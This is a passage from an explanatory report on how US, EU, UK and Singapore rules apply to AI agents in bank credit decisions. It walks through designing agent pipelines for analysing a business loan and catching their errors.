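Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's 16 components. Before it deploys an agent, a bank may write down what the agent is for, who may start it, which data and systems it can reach, what it may do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The factors for rating risk include reversibility, financial impact and autonomy. The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each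 output before the bank uses it, as a credit officer does with a draft memorandum. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system work and can step in, as an officer might while an agent renews hundreds of small overdrafts. The second kind requires that the person be able to intervene in practice, which an officer may be unable to do if the agent finishes a case every few seconds.

The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks, and the agency does not expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Yet banks usually comply closely with such documents, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. They have good reason to, because knowing what an examiner may ask lets a bank prepare its answers. The Treasury's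 voluntary AI risk framework for financial firms could also become a reference point for regulators and auditors, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number. In September 2026 their umbrella group published a guide with questions, documents to request and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The guide covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Exam Prep* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls the question of where the bank uses AI "deceptively simple". A bank can list the agents it bought, but it may not know that an analyst has been pasting borrowers' accounts into a personal chatbot.

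### Giving reasons for a refusal

The most important American statute for an agent's work on business loans is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age, and requires lenders to explain refusals. It covers companies as well as individuals. Regulation B implements the Act and sets out the details.

A lender's duties under Regulation B depend on the type of applicant. The lender must normally give a consumer a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Businesses with revenue of up to $1m a year get similar protection, with some flexibility in how the lender delivers the notice. For larger businesses, the lender must give its decision within a reasonable time and provide written reasons if the business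 asks for them within 60 days.

If the pump maker were American, it would belong to the last group. If the committee offers 8m instead of the 10m requested and the company turns the offer down, that also counts as a refusal, and the company may ask for the reasons.

The reasons must be the main ones the lender actually acted on. A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. "Debt service cover of 1.19, below our minimum of 1.20" would be acceptable.

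This creates a problem when a committee relies on an agent's recommendation. A language model can write convincing reasons for almost any conclusion, and those reasons may not match what produced the recommendation. If the committee refuses a loan because it has checked the cover itself, its reason is clear, but if it refuses because the agent recommended refusal, it may be passing on an explanation that nobody at the bank can vouch for. A bank can avoid much of this problem by having the people who refuse a loan write down their own reasons at the time, instead of asking the agent for reasons when the borrower's letter arrives.

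### European guidance on credit decisions

The EBA's loan origination guidelines cover loans to consumers and to companies of all sizes. Although they are guidance, EU law requires banks and national supervisors to make every effort to comply with them, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must explain why.

The EBA wrote the guidelines in 2020, before banks had agents, but in broad terms. Under the guidelines, a bank's lending policy should identify the products, customer groups and limits for which the bank allows automated decisions. The bank should define the powers of each person who takes credit decisions and the limits of any automated model that takes them. If it uses automated models to assess borrowers, it should understand the models' data, assumptions and limitations. It should also be able to trace their inputs and outputs, regularly test the quality of their results,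 and give staff a way to override them.

These passages could well cover an agent that only drafts the assessment of the pump maker's forecasts, because the EBA refers to models for assessing creditworthiness as well as for making decisions. The requirement to understand the model would then be difficult to meet. A bank can trace which documents an agent read and which figures it copied, but it can't explain how a language model weighed the order book against the founder's plans the way it can explain a scorecard with twelve variables.

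The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has no separate rulebook for AI in lending. Its 2025 guide to internal models lets banks use machine learning in the models that determine their capital requirements if they can explain the results and justify the complexity. This condition affects risk grades more than credit memoranda. According to Anand and colleagues, the ECB and the Bank of England have also been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they fear rapid advances in AI could disrupt financial markets. For a lender, this might mean showing that analysts could process loans by hand if the agents failed for a week.

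### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Individuals in the EU have stronger protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the person may demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

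The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores for individuals. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA explained in outline how its scoring worked but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

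The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which was plainly automated. The score also affected the applicant significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

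The Court also worried that the law would have a gap if only the lender's act counted as the decision. The applicant could not get a proper explanation of the score from the lender, which had not calculated it, and SCHUFA would have no duty to give one because it had not made the decision.

An agent's recommendation looks, if anything, more like a decision than a score does, because "decline" needs no interpretation. But the gap that troubled the Court is smaller when the agent belongs to the bank, because the bank both runs the agent and takes the final decision, and can be held to account for both. It then matters whether the employee's review is real. EU data protection authorities have said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that a token gesture does not count.

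Suppose an agent recommends refusing loans to 100 sole traders and officers refuse 97 of them. The officers might be accepting whatever the agent recommends, or the agent might usually be right. To find out, the bank could have officers decide a comparable sample of applications without seeing the recommendations. If they still refuse about 97%, they probably aren't relying heavily on the recommendations. If they refuse only 70%, the recommendations are changing many outcomes, and the bank would struggle to argue that its officers make the decisions.

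The reasoning applies less when the agent only extracts facts, because an agent that copies a monthly income of €2,400 from a payslip hasn't judged the applicant. But if a fixed rule then refuses everyone below €2,500 and no person looks at the case, the whole chain is automated and Article 22 applies.

None of this helps the pump maker, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. But the founder could at least argue that Article 22 applies if an agent's assessment of the founder's house and savings largely settles whether the bank accepts the guarantee. Nobody has yet tested that argument before the Court of Justice.

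The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers the right to human intervention, an explanation and a review whenever the credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. A consumer could invoke these rights even if an officer carefully reviewed the agent's work, so what counts as "solely" automated matters less for consumer credit.

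### The AI Act's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act puts stricter legal duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons. That credit category does not include assessments of companies, so it does not cover the agent that analyses the pump maker. It probably does cover an agent that assesses the founder as a guarantor.

An exemption covers systems that carry out only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile people. Automated evaluation of someone's economic situation is profiling. An agent that finds the founder's tax returns and puts them in the right folder could qualify, but not if it also judges whether the founder could pay €1m.

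A bank that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the system is used for credit assessments, the bank must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. Makers of these systems have more duties, and a bank that builds its own agent may be both maker and user. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

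As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date for credit assessment to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Only an amending law can move the date, so a bank should take the date from the amended text of the Act, not from older compliance plans.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has set out model risk principles. Since May 2024, these have applied to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. They are supervisory expectations, not law, and they cover models in every kind of lending.

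The PRA defines a model more broadly than American regulators do. The method must be quantitative, but the inputs and outputs may be qualitative. A language model is a quantitative method that turns text into text, so an agent's written assessment of the pump maker can count as the output of a model. A British bank would therefore find it hard to leave a credit agent off its list of models. The PRA also encourages banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based systems that aren't models.

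The senior managers regime is binding. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators had trouble holding individual bankers responsible for failures. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, regulators can take action against the manager personally, but they must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Since 2025 the government has proposed reforms that would cut the regime's paperwork but keep personal accountability. The regime covers both company and consumer lending. A chief risk officer can't answer a regulator by blaming the agent, and has to show that the bank tested the agent and limited what it could do.

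Singapore's approach matters to DBS, whose agents draft memoranda for corporate loans. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk that cover all lending and explicitly include generative AI and agents. Under the draft, a bank keeps an inventory of its AI and rates each use by its impact, complexity and how much the bank relies on it. MAS proposed giving firms twelve months to adapt after the final version is issued. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider a bank's failure to follow them when it assesses the bank's risk.

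Treating reliance as a separate factor is useful because the same agent then counts as less risky when an analyst rewrites its draft than when the analyst merely signs it.

### How the rules change the division of tasks

The task ratings from the previous section mostly stay the same under the law for the pump maker's loan. For smaller loans, the borrower's legal form can matter more than the amount.

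| Rule | Status | Borrowers it covers | Does it apply to agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Guidance, not enforceable | All | No |
| OCC examiner framework | Guidance for examiners | All | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Law | All, with lighter notice duties for larger companies | Yes, whatever the technology |
| EBA loan origination guidelines | Guidance that banks must make every effort to follow | Companies and consumers | Probably, if the agent assesses the borrower |
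| GDPR, Article 22 | Law | Individuals, including sole traders | Yes, if the decision is solely automated |
| EU AI Act, high-risk class | Law | Individuals, including sole traders | Yes, if the agent assesses creditworthiness |
| UK model risk principles | Supervisory expectations | All | Probably |
| UK senior managers regime | Law | All | Yes, through the responsible manager |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Guidance, as drafted in 2025 | All | Yes |

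When an agent renews a €20,000 overdraft for any customer who meets every written condition, the requirements on the bank depend on whether the customer is a limited company or a sole trader, even though the sum and the work are the same. For a small limited company in the EU, the bank needs the controls the EBA describes and a lending policy that permits the automated decision. For a sole trader, it also needs one of the three grounds in Article 22 and a person to whom the customer can appeal, and it has to treat the agent as high-risk once the high-risk duties apply.

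A bank that sorts loans only by size and complexity would put both customers in the automatic tier. It needs to check the borrower's legal form first and then look for guarantors, because a personal guarantee adds an individual to a company's file. The easiest solution may be to have the agent analyse the company and leave the guarantor's finances to an analyst. The analyst's work would add little to the cost of a loan the size of the pump maker's, but it would use up much of the saving on a €20,000 overdraft.

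### Should supervisors have left agents out?

People who agree that agents carry risks disagree about the American agencies' decision to exclude them from the April guidance. The American Banker opinion piece defends the decision. The 2011 guidance was written for models with defined inputs and a documented method, which a bank could validate before use. Vendors update advanced AI models continuously, and staff find untested uses for them, so the piece calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible". It argues that a fixed framework would soon be out of date and might stop banks from using AI to defend themselves against attackers who face no such limits. It also holds that banks remain responsible for the risk despite the exclusion.

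Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use to make sure AI systems operate safely.

Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, sees a gap in accountability and asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual, not the committee, who answers for each agent in its critical processes. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, because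 those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If examiners find it harder to object, their general powers are a weaker substitute for guidance than Harker's argument implies.

The pace of change is a good argument against detailed tests, which might require a bank to revalidate an agent every time a vendor updated it, but a weaker one against general principles. SR 26-2 is short, flexible and unenforceable, and much of it would suit an agent well. For example, the agencies want experts with enough independence and standing to challenge a model and get it changed. The PRA's broad definition and the Singapore draft show that supervisors can cover agents without prescribing how to test them.

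The agencies have some reason to worry that principles will turn into checklists. Orrick reports complaints that banks, especially small ones, had to apply the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended. If the agencies had included agents in April, some examiners might have demanded the same paperwork for a drafting tool as for a capital model.

However, the exclusion also gives banks an incentive to replace statistical models with agents, which are harder to check. A bank that estimates the probability of default with a statistical model has guidance to follow on validation, monitoring and documentation. That guidance no longer applies if the bank instead uses an agent that reads the file and proposes a probability. A careful bank would apply the same principles anyway, but a careless one could cut corners, and its examiner would have to rely on general powers or on the OCC's new framework,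 which sets no expectations for banks. The exclusion was defensible as a pause while the agencies learned how banks use agents, but it becomes harder to defend as more banks use them for the analysis behind large loans.

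## Preparing the credit analysis with agents

Supervisors let banks design most of the analysis. At each step, banks have to choose which parts to give to a language model and which to ordinary code. A language model can find the rent in a badly scanned lease, which code usually can't. Ordinary code follows fixed instructions, so the same input always gives the same output, and it can repeat a calculation such as dividing €30m by €10m without anyone needing to check the answers.

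### Collecting the documents

The agent starts from the bank's list of required documents. For the pump maker, it might find three years of accounts but no forecast for the new production hall, ask the company for one and file the reply. Code can do most of the rest, including keeping the list, checking dates and recording where each document came from. If a country has a public register of company accounts, code can also fetch the accounts from it, which is safer than having an agent search the web. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes a system for investors that takes accounts from an official national register, so that an auditor can trace the figures.

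The typical error at this step is collecting a document that looks right but isn't. Suppose a holding company owns the pump maker and has itself borrowed €5m. If the agent collects only the pump maker's accounts, every item on the list will be ticked, but the bank won't see the holding company's debt.

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes a system that prepares presentations for corporate and investment banks, including papers for credit committees. An early version filled in a list of required fields, checked them for gaps and conflicts, and then ran a second search only for what the check had found. If information that only the bank holds is unavailable, the current version records it as a named gap. McKinsey is more relaxed about poor data, and says that agents can help correct for it and still produce accurate outputs. Agents may be able to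 correct a misspelt company name, but if the file has no recent valuation of a factory, it is much more important for the credit committee to know this than to have a plausible estimate.

### Spreading the accounts

Every company arranges its accounts a little differently, so copying them into the bank's format takes some judgement. The agent decides where each line belongs. Code then checks that the lines add up to the totals in the accounts, that assets equal liabilities plus equity, and that last year's closing cash equals this year's opening cash. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) recommends the same kind of test for public fiscal documents, where items have to add up to reported totals at several levels. When a sum fails, staff also know roughly where to look for the error.

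These tests are much better at catching errors that stop a total from adding up than errors within a total. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to create faulty statements for experiments by changing a number, adding or deleting a row, or moving a row to the wrong category, such as listing money owed to suppliers as an asset. Each change should produce at least one such mismatch. But suppose €2m of the pump maker's debt is a loan from its founder, and the agent enters it under "other liabilities". The balance sheet still balances, so the tests miss the error, and the bank calculates leverage from €28m of debt and gets 2.8 instead of 3.0.

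### Calculating the ratios

Code should do all the arithmetic. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on spreadsheets that resemble those of private equity funds. The three best models answered 94% of simple look-up questions correctly, but only 33% of questions that asked for the median ratio of debt to earnings. These models date from early 2026 or before and worked from plain text without a calculator, so current ones would probably do better. Even with better models, code would still be easier to check, because staff can test a formula thoroughly once and reuse it, whereas they would have to keep checking samples of a model's arithmetic.

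A model can still misstate a correct ratio when it writes the text. Gibert and colleagues address this by storing every figure in a registry with its unit, its period, and any source or formula it has. The text cites each figure by a key, which code replaces with the value. In the pump maker's memorandum, the model would write a key for leverage and code would insert 3.0. If the model typed "about 3.0" itself, a check would reject the passage. Another check compares the wording with the figures, so a heading about falling debt fails if the registry shows that leverage has risen.

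Most of the remaining errors come from definitions. Some lenders measure leverage by net debt, which is debt minus cash. If the pump maker had €4m in cash, an agent that used net debt would report leverage of 2.6, although this bank's policy refers to total debt. The arithmetic would be correct and every figure would have a source. The bank can prevent this error by fixing the formula for each policy ratio in code, so that the agent doesn't choose it.

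### Assessing the business and its industry

This step needs a language model more than any other, because the evidence is mainly text, such as news, trade reports, meeting notes and customer contracts. Code can filter articles by date, remove duplicates and match the company's registration number, so that the agent doesn't use news about a similarly named company. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes building reports from news and splitting the writing into smaller tasks. The model still has to work out what the evidence means for repayment, and the typical error is a one-sided reading. An agent that finds five articles about growing demand for pumps may write a confident paragraph about sales and leave out the competitor that is opening a factory nearby.

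One possible remedy is to make agents argue both sides. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI*, compared two systems that assess a company's ability to repay from non-financial information. In the simpler system, a single agent lists the favourable and adverse signals. In the other, six agents hold a debate. Three of them (A1, A2 and A3) argue that the company's ability to repay is good and three (N1, N2 and N3) argue that it is at risk. They follow a format named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge advances when people try to refute each other's claims. The debate has ten steps:

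1. A1 presents the case for the company, with at least three favourable signals.
2. N3 questions A1's evidence and logic.
3. N1 presents the case against, with recent evidence of risk.
4. A3 questions N1 and suggests other explanations.
5. A2 rebuts N1, with new evidence or a new reading of the old.
6. N1 questions A2's rebuttal.
7. N2 rebuts A1's opening case.
8. A1 questions N2's rebuttal.
9. A3 sums up for the company without adding evidence.
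10. N3 sums up against it in the same way.

Another agent then turns the debate into a report that keeps both sides' arguments and doesn't name a winner. Oddly, four of the format's ten steps produce questions, but none is set aside for answering them, so a good question may get no more than a mention in the closing statements.

In a survey, credit professionals said they needed about 1,900 seconds, or 32 minutes, to produce such a report. The single agent took about 12 seconds and the debate about 92. Nobody timed the professionals' work, and the systems drew on a database that the researchers assumed another agent would keep up to date. Neither system's time includes a person reading the report. The debate's extra 80 seconds hardly matter on a loan of €10m, although Lee and colleagues treat them as a trade-off.

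Three relationship managers and two credit specialists then rated the reports without knowing which system had written them.

| Measure | Single agent (median) | Debate (median) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.141 |
| Adequate explanation (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.002 |
| Practical use (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.002 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 52.5 | 62.5 | 0.018 |

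The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the debate did better on everything except trustworthiness, which is arguably what a bank should care about most. The debate reports covered slightly fewer topics than the single agent's (six or seven against seven to nine) but developed many of them further. A credit officer might prefer the single agent's wider coverage, because omitting a risk does more harm than covering it briefly.

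The evidence is thin. The study covers three South Korean companies and five raters, and both systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might write a balanced report without a debate. The raters saw no reports by human analysts, so we can't tell from their scores whether either system matches a person. Nobody compared the reports with what happened to the companies' loans, so we also don't know whether the debate reports, which the professionals found more useful, were right.

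Both systems also followed a guideline for interpreting ten factors, and some of its rules are questionable. Under the guideline, rising web searches for a company and government support both count as favourable. But searches can also rise after bad news, such as a product fire, and some companies get government support because they are in trouble. The opposing team could point out these problems, but its instructions contain the same guideline.

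### Testing the file against lending policy

Code should handle the many policy rules that are simple comparisons, such as whether cover is at least 1.20 or whether the loan is within the limit for its industry. An agent is more useful for rules about content, such as one that requires a proper analysis of the borrower's sector, because a person or a model has to read the file to check whether it contains that analysis.

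Voboril's policy checker at Erste Bank is the most informative published test of this step because it used real loan files. In the first stage, an agent went through the policy's 90 paragraphs and turned them into rules. It kept a paragraph only if it set a requirement for what a loan file must contain and at least one sample file had that kind of information.

Voboril ran this stage five times to see whether the results were stable. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules. Across all five runs there were 37 different rules. Of these, 33 appeared every time, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. Voboril kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs. Staff can read and correct the list before anyone uses it, which is a good reason to separate this stage from the checking.

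The second question removes requirements that belong in other systems, as intended, but it could also remove a requirement that account managers habitually ignore. If none of the sample files contained a sector analysis, the agent might conclude that the rule requiring one doesn't concern loan files. An expert who knows the policy should therefore check the rejected paragraphs too.

In the second stage, the system tested 11 other loan files against the 36 rules, which makes 396 checks.

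| Verdict | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 | 73% |
| Policy exception | 41 | 10% |
| Non-compliant | 38 | 10% |
| Missing information | 25 | 6% |
| Manual review required | 2 | 1% |

The checker correctly marked 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew were in the files. In one miss, the model identified the exception but returned "compliant" because the account manager had already mentioned it in the file. That is mostly a labelling problem, and a clearer instruction might fix it. In the other, more serious miss, a new loan had no covenants, but its file listed those of an earlier loan at the end. The model couldn't match them to the right loan and didn't flag the missing protection. An account manager who knew the customer would probably have noticed at once.

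The checker also found problems that people had overlooked. It correctly marked exceptions that nobody had recorded, including one for missing collateral. In one file, it determined from the company's turnover that a short form on environmental and social risk was required instead of the full questionnaire, and that the form was missing. In another, it found large gaps in the financial analysis. It also reported that a file lacked the required analysis of industry risk. The analysis was missing from the documents the checker had received, but those were incomplete, so the bank may have had it elsewhere.

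Some of the checker's findings were false alarms. Voboril says that it tends to flag too much rather than too little, but gives no rate, because an expert examined only selected findings. Classifying all of them would have taken too much expert time. The 13 known exceptions also can't show how many exceptions the checker misses. Staff had already found most of them, so an exception that both the staff and the model overlooked wouldn't appear in the count.

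The workload is easier to estimate. Of the 396 checks, 106 produced a verdict other than "compliant", which is nearly ten per file, although several can concern the same problem. If an officer spent five minutes on each, a file would take about 50 minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on finding missing collateral on a large loan. But officers who find that most alarms are false may start to dismiss them all, so the bank should count false alarms from the start.

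### Drafting the memorandum

The agent then combines the figures, the assessment of the business and the results of the policy check into a paper. Code can insert the figures and standard passages, and can block a paper that has an empty section. The typical error at this stage is one of emphasis, such as calling the pump maker's cover of 1.25 "comfortable" when a 4% fall in cash would bring it down to the limit. A check of the numbers alone will miss this error because the 1.25 is correct.

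In the early version of Gibert and colleagues' system, the model wrote separate papers for the executive committee, the risk committee and the client from a single file of figures. Later passes could improve the style but not recalculate anything. If a review found a mistake, staff had to correct the step that caused it and regenerate all the papers. This rule would suit a bank, because an analyst who corrects the pump maker's maintenance spending only in the memorandum leaves the wrong figure in the spreadsheet, and the next annual review will start from it.

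The current system runs a fairly small model on its own servers, which helps keep client information confidential. Five AI judges rated the system's text between 20 and 34 points higher, out of 95, than text the same model wrote directly from a short prompt. They rated it about level with text from Claude Opus, a larger model that wrote without the registry and checks. This suggests a well-designed process can make up for a weaker model, at least by AI judges' ratings. No bankers scored the papers, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number checks from that of the prepared passages and page plans.

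### A one-off gain in the pump maker's accounts

An error can pass through all six steps while each appears to work. Suppose the pump maker sold an old warehouse last year for €1m more than its value in the accounts. The company included this gain in "other operating income", so it is part of the €10m of EBITDA. The gain won't recur, so the bank should leave it out when judging whether the company can pay its debts over the next five years.

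The agent collects the right accounts and copies every line correctly, and the totals add up. Code then calculates the two ratios from EBITDA of €10m, and both pass.

| Measure | With the gain | Without the gain | The bank's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | €10m | €9m | none |
| Leverage | €30m / €10m = 3.0 | €30m / €9m = 3.33 | at most 3.5 |
| Cash for debt payments | €8.5m | €7.5m | none |
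| Debt service cover | €8.5m / €6.8m = 1.25 | €7.5m / €6.8m = 1.10 | at least 1.20 |

Without the gain, leverage still passes but cover clearly fails. The company would need €8.16m of cash to reach cover of 1.20 and is €0.66m short. The table assumes that tax stays the same. If the company paid a one-off €0.25m of tax on the gain, cover would still fail at 1.14. The error is material because the loan needs a policy exception that nobody has requested.

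The mistake also affects the text. If EBITDA was €9m the year before, the agent will report 11% growth. Its section on the business may then explain the growth, perhaps by pointing to strong demand for industrial pumps, and cite real articles in support. This gives the reader two reasons to believe in the growth, a figure and an explanation, but both result from the same mistake about the warehouse.

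A note to the accounts probably mentions the sale, and the cash flow statement usually subtracts such a gain from operating profit because the money from the sale appears elsewhere. A few lines of code could look for that entry and stop the calculation until an analyst decides how to treat it. This wouldn't catch a one-off gain without its own line, such as a refund from a supplier, so the agent should also read the notes and list every unusual item. The analyst can check a list of five items in a few minutes, which is much quicker than searching 60 pages of accounts.

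### Agents that check other agents

Many designs add agents whose only job is to find such mistakes. McKinsey describes a design with three layers. Agents in the first layer read the reports, calculate the measures and draft the text. Those in the second check each step for missing data, faulty logic and departures from policy, and those in the third compile the results into a draft for the credit officer. The second layer might include a "critic" agent that comments on the quality of the data and drafts, and a "control" agent that compares the work with the bank's standards and makes sure the system documents its actions.

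Dividing the work gives each agent a shorter instruction and fewer documents, and lets staff see at which step a figure went wrong. But a second agent is a less independent check than a second person might be. If both agents use the same model, they were trained on the same text and are likely to misread the same things. A model that treats "other operating income" as ordinary earnings while spreading the accounts will probably do so again while checking them.

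Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Models grading other models tended to overrate weaker ones because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

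These models are now old, but a newer study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It compared language models with cheaper systems that only choose among fixed answers, using the same material for both, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. It then examined the cases in which one of the cheaper systems was most confident but wrong, according to human graders. The language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96% of these cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models also repeated the errors. Some of these "errors" may reflect different grading standards, since people often disagree about how good an essay is. There is less room for disagreement about whether cover is 1.25 or 1.10, so the 96% figure may overstate the problem for credit analysis.

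A calculation shows why the overlap matters. Suppose the first agent makes a material error in 4 of every 100 files, and the checker catches 80% of the errors that don't come from a weakness the two agents share.

| Shared weaknesses | Errors that remain in 100 files |
|---|---|
| None | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Behind half of the errors | 2 + (2 × 0.2) = 2.4 |
| Behind all of the errors | 4 |

A bank that assumed the errors were independent would expect fewer than one bad file in 100. If half of the errors were shared, it would have three times as many. The checker would also have reported each of those files as sound, which could make the credit officer less careful.

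A checker may also fail because it sees the wrong material, whichever model it uses. If it reads only the draft memorandum, it can't discover the warehouse sale. Likewise, six agents could debate the pump maker's prospects while all accepting EBITDA of €10m. A checker that has the sources may still not use them well. In a health research project, *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers deliberately put errors into a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it. The model didn't detect swapped columns or swapped rows, and it cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. The equivalent in a bank would be a checker that confirms last year's sales as this year's and cites a page as evidence.

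A bank can make the second look more independent in several ways:

- It can use code wherever a test is possible, because code doesn't share a language model's habits.
- It can have the checker work out the key figures from the accounts before it sees the draft, and let code compare the two sets.
- It can compare the accounts with a separate source, such as the company's tax returns or the payments through its account at the bank.
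- It can use a model from another developer, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this will help less than it seems.

The checker also needs a specific task. An instruction like "Review this memorandum" tends to produce a general comment on quality. For financial documents, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) gives the model a list of error types with definitions and examples, and requires it to quote the exact words that contain each error. Code can then confirm that those words appear in the document. A list like this would help with the warehouse if it included one-off gains, but the model may look less carefully for errors that aren't on it. A bank could run one check with the list and another without it.

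In the early version of Gibert and colleagues' system, the model that reviewed the papers was at least as strong as the one that wrote them, and it started without any memory of the writing. A script checked every figure before the review, so the reviewer could concentrate on the scope, the argument and the stress cases. This order is sensible because there is little point in having a model review an argument whose numbers may still change.

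### Three designs compared

Researchers have built several credit systems that divide the work among agents, and they differ most in what produces the final result.

| System | Borrowers | What the agents do | What produces the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditXAI | US companies | Assess business, financial and governance risk, combine the ratings and write a report | A "chief analyst" agent |
| MASCA | Individuals | Prepare the data, assess risks and rewards, and weigh them | A final agent that approves or refuses |
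| CredWise | Individuals | Send each question to the right tool and gather evidence | A statistical model estimates the risk and a person decides |

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CreditXAI*, arranged seven agents in layers and tried to reproduce the grades that rating agencies give to companies. The full system was right 73% of the time, against 65% for its best single agent, which analysed financial data, so combining specialists seems to help. But much of the accuracy came from the companies' earlier ratings, which the agents could see. Without this history, the financial agent's accuracy fell from 65% to 28%, and that of the agent for business risk from 54% to about 1%. Because ratings change slowly, a bank would want to compare the system with a rule that simply repeats last year's rating. The pump maker has no agency rating to start from. Even a perfect score would show only that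 the system agrees with the agencies, which are sometimes wrong about who will repay.

In *MASCA*, Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues (2025) let agents make the whole decision on 200 people in a German credit dataset. A version that mixed GPT-4o and o3-mini reached 60% accuracy, while versions that used only one of them reached 51% and 53.5%. Mixing models did not always help, since a mix of o3-mini with a third model reached only 48.5%. All four versions were less accurate than a rule that approved everyone. The published precision and recall imply that 132 of the 200 people were good risks, so that rule would have been right 66% of the time. The researchers also changed the applicant's gender from male to female in 115 cases and left everything else the same. The outcome changed in 14 of them, which would expose a real lender to claims of discrimination.

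*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) gives its agents much less to do. A statistical model estimates the probability of default from 18 facts about the borrower and the loan. The agents send each question to the right component, which may retrieve a passage of lending policy or query the loan database. They have read-only access to the database, and nothing they find changes the estimate. The system shows the estimate, the policy text and the portfolio figures separately to keep reviewers from mistaking a generated explanation for the statistical model's output. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025), a review of 60 papers, describes other ways to combine language models with statistical models. In some of these, the statistical model uses signals that the language model extracts from text, so a misreading by the language model could change the estimate.

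CredWise's statistical model isn't especially accurate. Tiwari trained it on loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. In that test, it missed 35% of the defaults and wrongly flagged 34% of the loans that borrowers repaid. But a bank can measure these error rates, because the model gives a definite answer for each loan and the dataset records whether the borrower repaid. The bank can then adjust the threshold for flagging a loan, or decide how much weight to give the model's estimates.

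For the pump maker, a bank could borrow this separation and still use agents more widely than CredWise does. Code would calculate leverage and cover, a statistical model would estimate the probability of default, and agents would read the documents, list unusual items and set out the arguments on both sides. The statistical model would be harder to build than one for consumers because there are fewer defaults to learn from. Tiwari's dataset has more than 268,000, whereas a bank that lends to a few thousand companies may see only a few dozen a year. Its estimate for any one company will therefore be rougher, and the credit analysis will depend more on somebody having read the note about the warehouse.

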